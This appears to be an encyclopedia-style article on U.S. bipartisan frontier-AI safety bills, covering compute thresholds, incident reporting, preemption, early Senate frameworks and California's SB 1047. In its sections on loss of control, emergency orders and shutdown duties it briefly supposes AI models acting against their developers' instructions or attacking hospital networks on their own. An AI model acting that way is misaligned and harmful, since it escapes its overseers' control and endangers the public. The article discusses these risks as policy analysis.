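# Bipartisan bills on frontier AI safety in the United States Congress

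## What a frontier-model bill is and how Congress handles one

Since 2023, Republicans and Democrats in the United States Congress have jointly proposed several bills about the worst things the most capable AI models might do. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. It might also act against its developer's or user's instructions in a way they cannot readily stop, which is called loss of control. By early December 2026, none of these bills had become law. At the state level, California's legislature passed the best-known early attempt, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. California and New York later enacted laws, and the federal bills draw on all three texts.

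Most of the federal bills cover a small class of AI models, place duties on the companies that build them, and specify what happens to state laws on the same subject. They target catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass casualties or very large property damage, and each bill sets its own thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), for example, sets them at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

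### Frontier models and the compute threshold

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A model that writes code, answers questions and operates other software might qualify, but a program that only plays chess does not, however well it plays.

"Most capable" is hard to define in a statute because capability is measured with tests, which go out of date quickly and give results only after the model is built. Most of the bills therefore use a stand-in, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output, and engineers can count the multiplications and additions this takes. The count is a useful proxy for capability because it is linked to scores on standard tests, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a study by Epoch AI, a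 research group that tracks AI training. A company can also tell in advance whether the law will apply, because it must buy or rent its chips before training starts.

The usual threshold is 10^26 training operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text. A model with a trillion weights would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need 116 days of uninterrupted work to reach it. That speed is roughly the peak for a standard AI chip of 2023, and chips rarely run at their peak for months, so training would take longer in practice.

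Some well-known models fall below the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts two of Anthropic's leading models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The larger figure is about a third of the threshold. The first model in Epoch AI's data to cross 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. This forecast suggests that dozens of models are above the threshold in 2026, out of a far larger number in use.

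The same projection passes 200 by 2030, which illustrates the weakness of a fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out, so the bar rises as the field grows. A threshold fixed in statute will, over time, cover models that are no longer near the frontier. It can also miss dangerous ones, since better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it, which helps only with the first problem.

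The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training on a finished model) together with the original training run, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it afterwards. Drafters seem to have accepted these difficulties to keep the law narrow. The Senate bill on federal testing from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes that threshold as deliberately high, to leave routine commercial AI alone. Some bills add a test of company size, so that the heavier duties fall on firms that can afford to meet them.

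### The legal tools, from weakest to strongest

The mildest tool is the published framework, a developer's public plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The plan might commit the company to test whether each new model can help someone make pathogens, and to hold the model back if it scores above a set level. This tool is mild because the company largely chooses what the plan contains. It is stronger if the law also requires the company to follow its own plan, as the FRONTIER Act would, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

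Incident-reporting rules require a developer to tell the government about what are usually called critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have to report a theft of its weights to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning about it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to alert law enforcement.

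An outside auditor may check whether a company did what its framework promised, or judge whether the framework itself is adequate. A company that faithfully carried out a poor plan would pass the first kind of audit but fail the second. The FRONTIER Act includes both a yearly compliance audit for large developers and, for the very largest, continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

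A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the law does not list the steps in advance. A court often decides only after the damage whether the company was careful enough, so the company has to guess beforehand what a judge would expect. Colorado wrote this kind of duty into a law on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, though the law did not deal with catastrophes. It called on developers and users to take reasonable care to protect consumers, according to a 2025 summary in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*.

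Approval before release means that a developer may not deploy a model until it has met some government condition. For example, a company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. The condition can be much lighter. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model without a current statement on file giving its owners, addresses and contacts, but nobody would examine the model. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had a stricter draft in September 2026, which combined a duty of care with a federal power to block models.

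An emergency order lets the government suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent danger. If a model already in use began breaking into hospital networks on its own, for example, the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to shut it off under the FRONTIER Act, at first for no more than 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding of danger. It is arguable whether this belongs above approval before release. An emergency order is more drastic, but it applies to one model after the danger has appeared and the government has to justify it, while an approval rule applies to every covered model and puts the burden of justification on the developer.

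### Floors and ceilings

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, or implicitly through a statute's structure and purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019).

The most important question for the AI bills is whether a federal standard is a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, cites the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor because it displaces state pollution standards weaker than the federal one and leaves stricter ones in force.

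Suppose Congress gives developers 72 hours to report a stolen model, and one state already requires a report within 24. If the federal rule is a floor, developers in that state must still report within 24 hours, but if it is a ceiling, the state deadline is void and they have the full 72.

A bill can set a ceiling on state law for some subjects and not others. The FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate, for example, how AI systems treat children. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the intended targets.

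Silence on this point is risky for anyone who wants states to keep their powers. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes struck down state laws because they conflicted with what it took to be Congress's goal of setting a regulatory ceiling. Advocates of state regulation therefore tend to ask explicitly for a floor. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen did so in 2025, after the Senate dropped a proposed ban on state AI laws.

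### How a bill moves

A bill starts with a sponsor, the member who introduces it, and cosponsors, who add their names. The FRONTIER Act is typical. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with five cosponsors on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it the same day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, and also to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

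Most bills stop in committee. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a markup, the session at which members propose amendments, vote on them, and then vote on sending the bill to the full chamber. Without a markup, a bill usually stays unchanged and doesn't advance. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the act, pressed for a markup in September 2026. He wanted to add language on containing AI models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

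The two committees that matter most for these bills are the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The House committee has jurisdiction over many AI and technology matters, and both Obernolte and Trahan sit on it, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's analysis of the broader draft from which the FRONTIER Act came. During 2026, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the Senate committee, and Maria Cantwell of Washington was its senior Democrat. Cruz said in September that the committee was working on a possible AI markup but that the question was whether the parties could agree, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

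A bill that gets through committee may still fail to become law. John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, got an AI bill through committee in the previous Congress, but it was never enacted. Bills fail partly because they run out of time. A Congress lasts two years, and any bill still pending at the end lapses. Bills pending in December 2026 will have to be reintroduced after the next Congress convenes in January.

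A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the House, but the Speaker largely controls what comes to a vote. In the Senate, any senator can prolong debate, and ending it takes 60 of the 100 votes, so most legislation needs 60 votes in practice. Some budget bills are exempt and can pass with a simple majority. Neither party has held 60 seats since 2010. For that reason, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, calls cooperation between the parties a crucial first step.

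The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that avoids a recorded vote as long as no senator objects. It suits uncontroversial measures, but a single senator can block it. On September 29, 2026, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act this way, and Cruz blocked the request by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

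Both chambers must pass the same text, which then goes to the president to sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The president's signature was not assured in 2026. Roll Call reported that in September President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Sponsors who cannot get a separate vote on their bill often try to attach it to a larger one. They favor the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades and members are reluctant to vote it down. It can include provisions that have little to do with defense. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a water resources act and a forestry act as separate divisions.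 An AI bill could be added the same way if the leaders negotiating the package agree to include it.

### Three meanings of "bipartisan"

In its loosest sense, "bipartisan" means only that a bill has sponsors from both parties. The FRONTIER Act began with three Republicans and three Democrats, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. One sponsor from each party is enough, and those two may not speak for their colleagues. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the broader draft behind that bill within hours of its release, even though the draft had Democratic supporters, according to DLA Piper.

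Winning over most members of both parties, in a committee or on the floor, is much harder. This has happened on AI, but not yet for a law on catastrophic risk. The GUARD Act, on chatbots and children, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ban on state AI laws, but that vote did not show agreement on what to enact. In mid-September 2026, according to Roll Call, no AI safety bill seemed to have a critical mass of support.

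"Bipartisan" can also describe agreement among voters. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI. A share that large must include most Republicans and most Democrats. But "guardrails" could mean anything from a published framework to an emergency order, while a member of Congress has to vote on a specific measure.

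## The first bipartisan Senate proposals, 2023 and 2024

Two groups of senators drew up early plans for federal control of advanced AI models. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who later wrote the 2025 bill on federal testing, published theirs in September 2023. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three colleagues followed in April 2024 with a narrower plan, which they turned into a bill that December. Both groups called their plans frameworks, meaning outlines of a future law, which are different from the frontier AI frameworks that developers write about their own models.

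### Licenses and lawsuits

Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. By September 2023 they had heard testimony from the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. In his office's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), Blumenthal called his and Hawley's framework "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable AI protections.

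The framework relied mainly on licensing. Its text is reproduced in AGORA's public database of AI policy documents as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies would have to register with a new independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers.

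The licensing requirement reaches well beyond catastrophic risk, and its boundary is vague. Without a compute threshold, a company whose model was somewhat weaker than GPT-4 could not have known whether it needed a license. At the subcommittee's hearing on September 12, 2023, Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked whether the license would be for training, selling or deploying a model, and whether the law should cover the most powerful models of the moment or everything above a fixed level of capability. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, answered that it should mostly be a license to deploy, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new Boeing aircraft before an airline can fly it. He had no answer on where to draw the line and said people in industry, government and universities were still working on it, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's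 *Oversight of A.I* (2025).

Under the framework, companies would also face enforcement by the oversight body and lawsuits from victims if their models breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm that a court would recognize. The senators wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from liability for their users' posts, does not cover AI. At the hearing, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, made a case for liability as well as licensing. He argued that companies turn audits and certifications into box-checking, which cannot replace liability when a system harms the public. The rest of the framework covered export controls, disclosure about training data, labels on deepfakes, and limits on children's use of generative AI.

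Hawley justified the framework by pointing to social media. He said Congress had "basically outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world," which then ran experiments on American children. He pressed Smith on why Microsoft let 13-year-olds use its Bing chatbot, which months earlier had urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Smith replied that he was not asking for trust, and that this was why the framework had a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet. The two men disagreed about Microsoft, but both assumed that a license could partly replace trust in the company.

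### National security and four risks

Separately, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held the first of his AI Insight Forums the day after that hearing, as Miller reported in *Transcript* (2023). At the forums, senators met privately with executives, researchers and advocates. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, submitted a written statement to one forum. He warned of a significant chance that careless development would put humanity's existence at risk, according to MIRI (2024). In May 2024, Schumer's working group of four senators published a roadmap that gave the committees topics to pursue but contained no bill.

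A month earlier, Romney's group, which also included Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Republican Jerry Moran of Kansas and independent Angus King of Maine, had addressed its own framework to that working group. The framework was limited to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. It took its compute threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A model above the threshold would be covered only if it was also general-purpose, or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

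The controls would begin with companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power, which would report big purchases to the government and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. A developer would notify the government before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and protect the model from theft. It would need a license before releasing the model, and the evaluation could consider only those safeguards. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), describes tiered licenses. The government might allow a developer to publish a low-risk model openly but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers.

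The senators left open who should run the system. Their first option was a new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Another was the Commerce Department, which already had a standards institute and an export-control bureau. A third was the Energy Department, which had the national laboratories and long experience handling nuclear secrets. Congress could also create a new agency, on the ground that these risks did not fit any existing one.

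This group justified its proposal almost entirely by the threat from hostile actors. Romney wanted to stop "foreign adversaries and bad actors" from misusing advanced AI, and Moran wanted to do so while keeping a competitive edge over adversaries, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office. This overlaps with Hawley's case, since he also worried about China and the 2023 framework included export controls. But Hawley saw the AI companies themselves as the likely source of harm, so it made sense to let their victims sue, while Romney's group saw them as a national asset that a hostile state might exploit or steal from, and proposed no private lawsuits.

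### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Romney introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, with the same three colleagues and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. They chose the Commerce Department, where the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office with $50 million in authorized funding. A Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience would lead the office. The bill added radiological risks to the original four and kept the 10^26 threshold. In Epoch AI's data, the first model to cross that threshold was Grok-3, which came out two months later, so the bill was about future models, as its sponsors acknowledged.

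Owners of the largest data centers would have to report the facilities' locations. The cutoff was a capacity of 10^20 operations a second, enough in theory to reach the training threshold in about 12 days. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to identify their foreign customers. Developers would follow federal standards for cybersecurity and for red-teaming (attacking their own models to find flaws).

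Before a model's release, the office would design an evaluation, and the developer would run it and send in the results. Senator Hassan's office called this a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The under secretary could then choose whether to open a review, and would have to finish any review within 90 days of accepting the developer's notice. If the safeguards were inadequate and the model endangered national security, the under secretary could prohibit its deployment. The developer would receive an explanation and could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

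This was weaker than the license in the April framework. A licensing system keeps a model off the market until the government approves it, while under the bill the government had to act to block a release. The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval" in their press release, and although the bill doesn't use those words, its structure comes close to one. It made release illegal only for models that the under secretary had prohibited, and it did not expressly require developers to wait out the 90 days, although the Commerce Secretary could set timelines by regulation. It was still a form of approval before release, because developers had to complete the evaluation and file the results first.

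Under the bill, anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison, and other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill had no preemption clause.

### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism dates from the summer of 2023, when licensing was still a general idea. The charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, had an obvious basis in the industry's own support for licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended it to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, supported it in September. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, made the complaint in its subtitle, "Non-proliferation only benefits incumbents."

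Blumenthal and Hawley responded by calling for strict conflict-of-interest rules at the oversight body. Those rules might keep regulators from favoring a future employer, but they would not address compliance costs that only a large company can afford. Smith himself warned at the hearing against a license so hard to get that only a few big companies could have one. Romney's group had a better reply, since few newcomers could pay for 10^26 operations of training and the rest would be exempt. Their bill also stated that new requirements should not bar new entrants, but only in a nonbinding "sense of Congress" provision.

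Some large companies opposed licensing too. IBM called it "an enormous obstacle," and both IBM and Google preferred to rely on existing agencies, according to Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023). *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, warned that an AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict agencies that already had authority. Blumenthal replied that the country has laws on airline and drug safety and still needs separate rules for cars and medical devices. He expected the new body to work alongside existing agencies. The 2024 bill went further by requiring its office to coordinate with eight of them.

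Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were harder to fit into a licensing scheme. Axios reported fears that licensing would harm them first. Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to Meta about the leak of its LLaMA model, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter "a threat made to open source" in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. According to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Thierer also argued that catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and doubted that China would follow the same rules. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, told the subcommittee that the weights of even a very large model fit on a USB drive, so the government could regulate use and deployment but would struggle to regulate creation.

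The tiered licenses of April 2024 were a partial answer, because they left room to publish low-risk models openly. The December bill dropped the tiers and counted open release as deployment, so releasing a large open model would be either allowed or prohibited, like any other deployment. Open release arguably warrants treatment at least this strict, since nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, but the bill offered no intermediate option for a model that was safe enough for vetted customers but too risky to publish.

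Other critics thought the evidence of danger was thin. Dally told the senators that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities) "is science fiction, not reality." Blumenthal answered that science fiction has a way of coming true, and that public fear mattered whether or not the facts supported it. This reply is weak because it gives no reason to think the fear is correct. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a more careful version of the objection. He wanted lawmakers to keep existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

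Romney's bill came close to adopting Casado's test. The office would first estimate how well a person could create, for example, a biological or cyber threat without a frontier model, and the evaluation would then measure any increase over that baseline. A model that only repeated information available in a library should pass. On whether such an increase was likely, the bill's findings cited warnings from defense, intelligence and energy officials, and mostly described what AI "could" do. In 2024 those findings were a reason to test models, but they did not show that any model should be kept off the market.

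MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the senators for addressing extreme risks but argued that the framework should cover loss of control as well as misuse, since an autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even if the people running it meant well. The December bill did not make this change. It barred the office from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and left other dangers to a study every two years.

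### What became of the proposals

Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the same subcommittee, thought the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and expected baby steps. The framework led to no licensing bill in that Congress. Hawley also tried to rush through a separate bill with Blumenthal by unanimous consent, according to Techdirt's *Josh Hawley Back To Try To Hotline His Awful AI/Section 230 Bill*. That bill would have removed Section 230 protection for AI, but it never became law.

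The two senators split the framework's ideas between later bills. One, on personal data and copyrighted work, included the right to sue, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from Senator Hawley's office. Their 2025 testing bill used the idea of setting a condition that must be met before release.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed Romney's bill in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* as the first federal bill for "robust oversight of frontier AI systems". The bill lapsed when the Congress ended on January 3, 2025, fifteen days after Romney introduced it. The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), lists no action after introduction, whereas the Thune–Klobuchar bill of the same period had cleared committee.

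Romney had announced in September 2023 that he would not run again, and his term ended with that Congress. Of the bill's two Republican sponsors, only Moran remained in the Senate. Romney had offered the bill as a starting point for Congress and the incoming Trump administration. On its first day, that administration revoked the executive order that his group had taken its compute threshold from.

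## California's SB 1047 and its veto

While Romney's group worked on a license for frontier models, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California on February 7, 2024. His bill took a different approach, leaving developers to judge for themselves whether a model was safe to release and letting the state's attorney general sue those who had been careless. Observers saw the bill as a potential blueprint for national AI law, according to Michigan Public (2024). This helps explain why members of Congress and national trade groups lobbied over a state bill.

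### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. In late August 2024, no existing model had reached the $100 million mark, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. Like Romney's bill, SB 1047 was about future models.

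The cost condition would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. On chips that perform 10^15 operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours. That costs $100 million only if a chip rents for at least $3.60 an hour, or $1.80 if the chips run at half speed. Below that price, the law would not have covered a model trained with just over 10^26 operations. This would have partly offset the increase over time in the number of models that pass a fixed compute threshold.

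Under a separate rule for fine-tuning, a company that further trained someone else's covered model became the developer of a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If the training used less computation, the original developer stayed responsible for the modified copy, but read literally, the text applied this only when the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less, which might be enough to remove a model's safeguards, seems to fall into neither category. This may have been a drafting mistake, since other provisions required the developer to test for the risks of later modifications.

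The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm," which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. The same thresholds applied when a model acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. The bill therefore covered loss of control, which Romney's bill later left to a study. A final clause added other grave harms of comparable severity.

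SB 1047 did not specify how many casualties count as "mass," whereas the FRONTIER Act gives a number. SB 1047 also excluded from critical harm anything that resulted from a model giving someone information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the developer would not have been responsible for it.

### What developers had to do

Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, an early form of the frontier AI framework. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm, how it would account for later modifications, and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

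A full shutdown meant halting training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Michigan Public called this a "kill switch," but it would not have stopped copies of an open model on other people's computers. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company relied on the model. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to be able to cut off a customer's training run and to check the identity of anyone buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

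Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. But no official had to agree with the developer's judgment, and the first compliance statement was due up to 30 days after release. These requirements were much lighter than the licensing that both groups of senators had proposed in Washington.

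A developer's main legal risk under the bill came from the duty to take reasonable care. Suppose a company found that its model could help someone make a pathogen, then released it with a filter that users defeated within a day. To decide whether the company had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its safety protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of its rivals, and how rigorously it had investigated the danger. None of these factors was conclusive, so a company that faithfully followed a poor protocol could still lose. If a company had taken every sensible precaution, it could avoid liability even after a disaster.

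### Audits, reports and lawsuits

From January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and to publish a redacted version of the audit. Developers would also have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Such incidents could include the theft of a model's weights, the failure of important controls, or a model acting without a user's request.

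Under the bill, employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, and the company could not stop them or retaliate. This protection extended to contractors and unpaid safety advisers. It also applied when an employee believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk, even if the company had broken no law and the model was not a covered one. That was useful because the people who first notice a danger may not know whether a statute applies to it.

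The bill would have let the attorney general sue over any violation. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to comply before any harm occurred. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to give victims a new right to sue. The California bill did not do this, but it left victims' existing rights in place.

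A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's rules on thresholds and audits. The bill also called for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups, if the legislature later funded it.

### Amendments and votes

The bill went through ten rounds of amendment, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The most contested changes came in August 2024, after advice from AI companies, including Anthropic. Wiener dropped the penalty of perjury for false compliance statements and a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, according to Wikipedia's article of the same name. Some founders feared prosecution over an honest mistake about a new technology, although perjury requires a knowing falsehood.

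Wiener also changed the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk to "reasonable care." The earlier wording could sound like a guarantee. Courts have long applied reasonable care as the ordinary standard in negligence cases. The changes were meant to ease fears in Silicon Valley, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) noted, but OpenAI and some other companies remained opposed.

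The bill passed the state Senate 32 to 1 in May, then the Assembly 48 to 16 on August 28. Early news reports gave 41 votes in favor because Assembly members can add their votes later. The Senate approved the amended text the next day, 30 to 9.

SB 1047 was mostly a Democratic bill. All four of its sponsors were Democrats, and when an Assembly committee approved it in June, eight Democrats voted yes and all three Republicans were absent, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*. On the Assembly floor, 46 Democrats and two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for it. Nine senators voted no in the final Senate vote, and the California State Senate (2024) membership list shows nine Republicans on that day, so the chamber probably split along party lines. Only one senator had voted no in May, which suggests that Republican opposition hardened over the summer. Mathis supported the bill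 for a reason similar to Hawley's in Washington: "It's time that Big Tech plays by some kind of a rule."

### Supporters and opponents

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," but he did not endorse it. Musk called the decision "a tough call" and compared AI to other risky products that governments regulate. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government "rather than a patchwork of state laws."

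Meta had particular reason to worry because it released its models' weights for anyone to download. It could not shut down those copies or monitor their use, yet it would still have owed a duty of care over many of them. Venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, also objected that the bill would discourage open models and burden startups. The bill would have affected startups mostly indirectly. Few could spend $100 million on training, but many built products on models that larger companies gave away.

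The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the trade group NetChoice and several other industry and free-market groups, objected to the bill's whole approach, complaining that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. That distinction is hard to maintain for a closed model, because the developer is often the only party able to prevent the misuse. It is easier to maintain for an open model, whose developer loses control of it at release.

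Researchers also disagreed about the bill. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the Université de Montréal, doubted that companies racing for market share would deal with the risks themselves, and said society could not let them "grade their own homework." Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would harm American innovation. According to Fortune (2024), her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, so she had a financial interest in the industry as well as expertise. Some people supported the bill against their employers' position. In September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter supporting it, according to the Wikipedia article.

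The most unusual opponents were members of Congress from Wiener's own party. On August 15, eight California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Four days later, two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wrote to the speaker of the Assembly. Their letter lists the other six signers as Scott Peters, Ro Khanna, Lou Correa, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas and Nanette Barragán (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Peters, who represents San Diego, later became a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed SB 1047 in a separate statement.

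The eight members complained that the bill expected developers to have complete control over how people used their products, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The final text required only reasonable care and excused developers from harms that their own work had not caused or materially enabled. But a developer of open models could not have known in advance how much care a court would consider reasonable.

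Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that the best defense against biological and nuclear weapons is to control the physical materials and equipment needed to make them. This is a sound point about uranium, but neither a cyberattack nor a model acting on its own needs special materials. Their stronger objection was that the tests and standards the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped, and that specialists disagreed even about definitions. A duty of reasonable care can adapt as testing improves, but in the meantime companies would have had little guidance on what it required.

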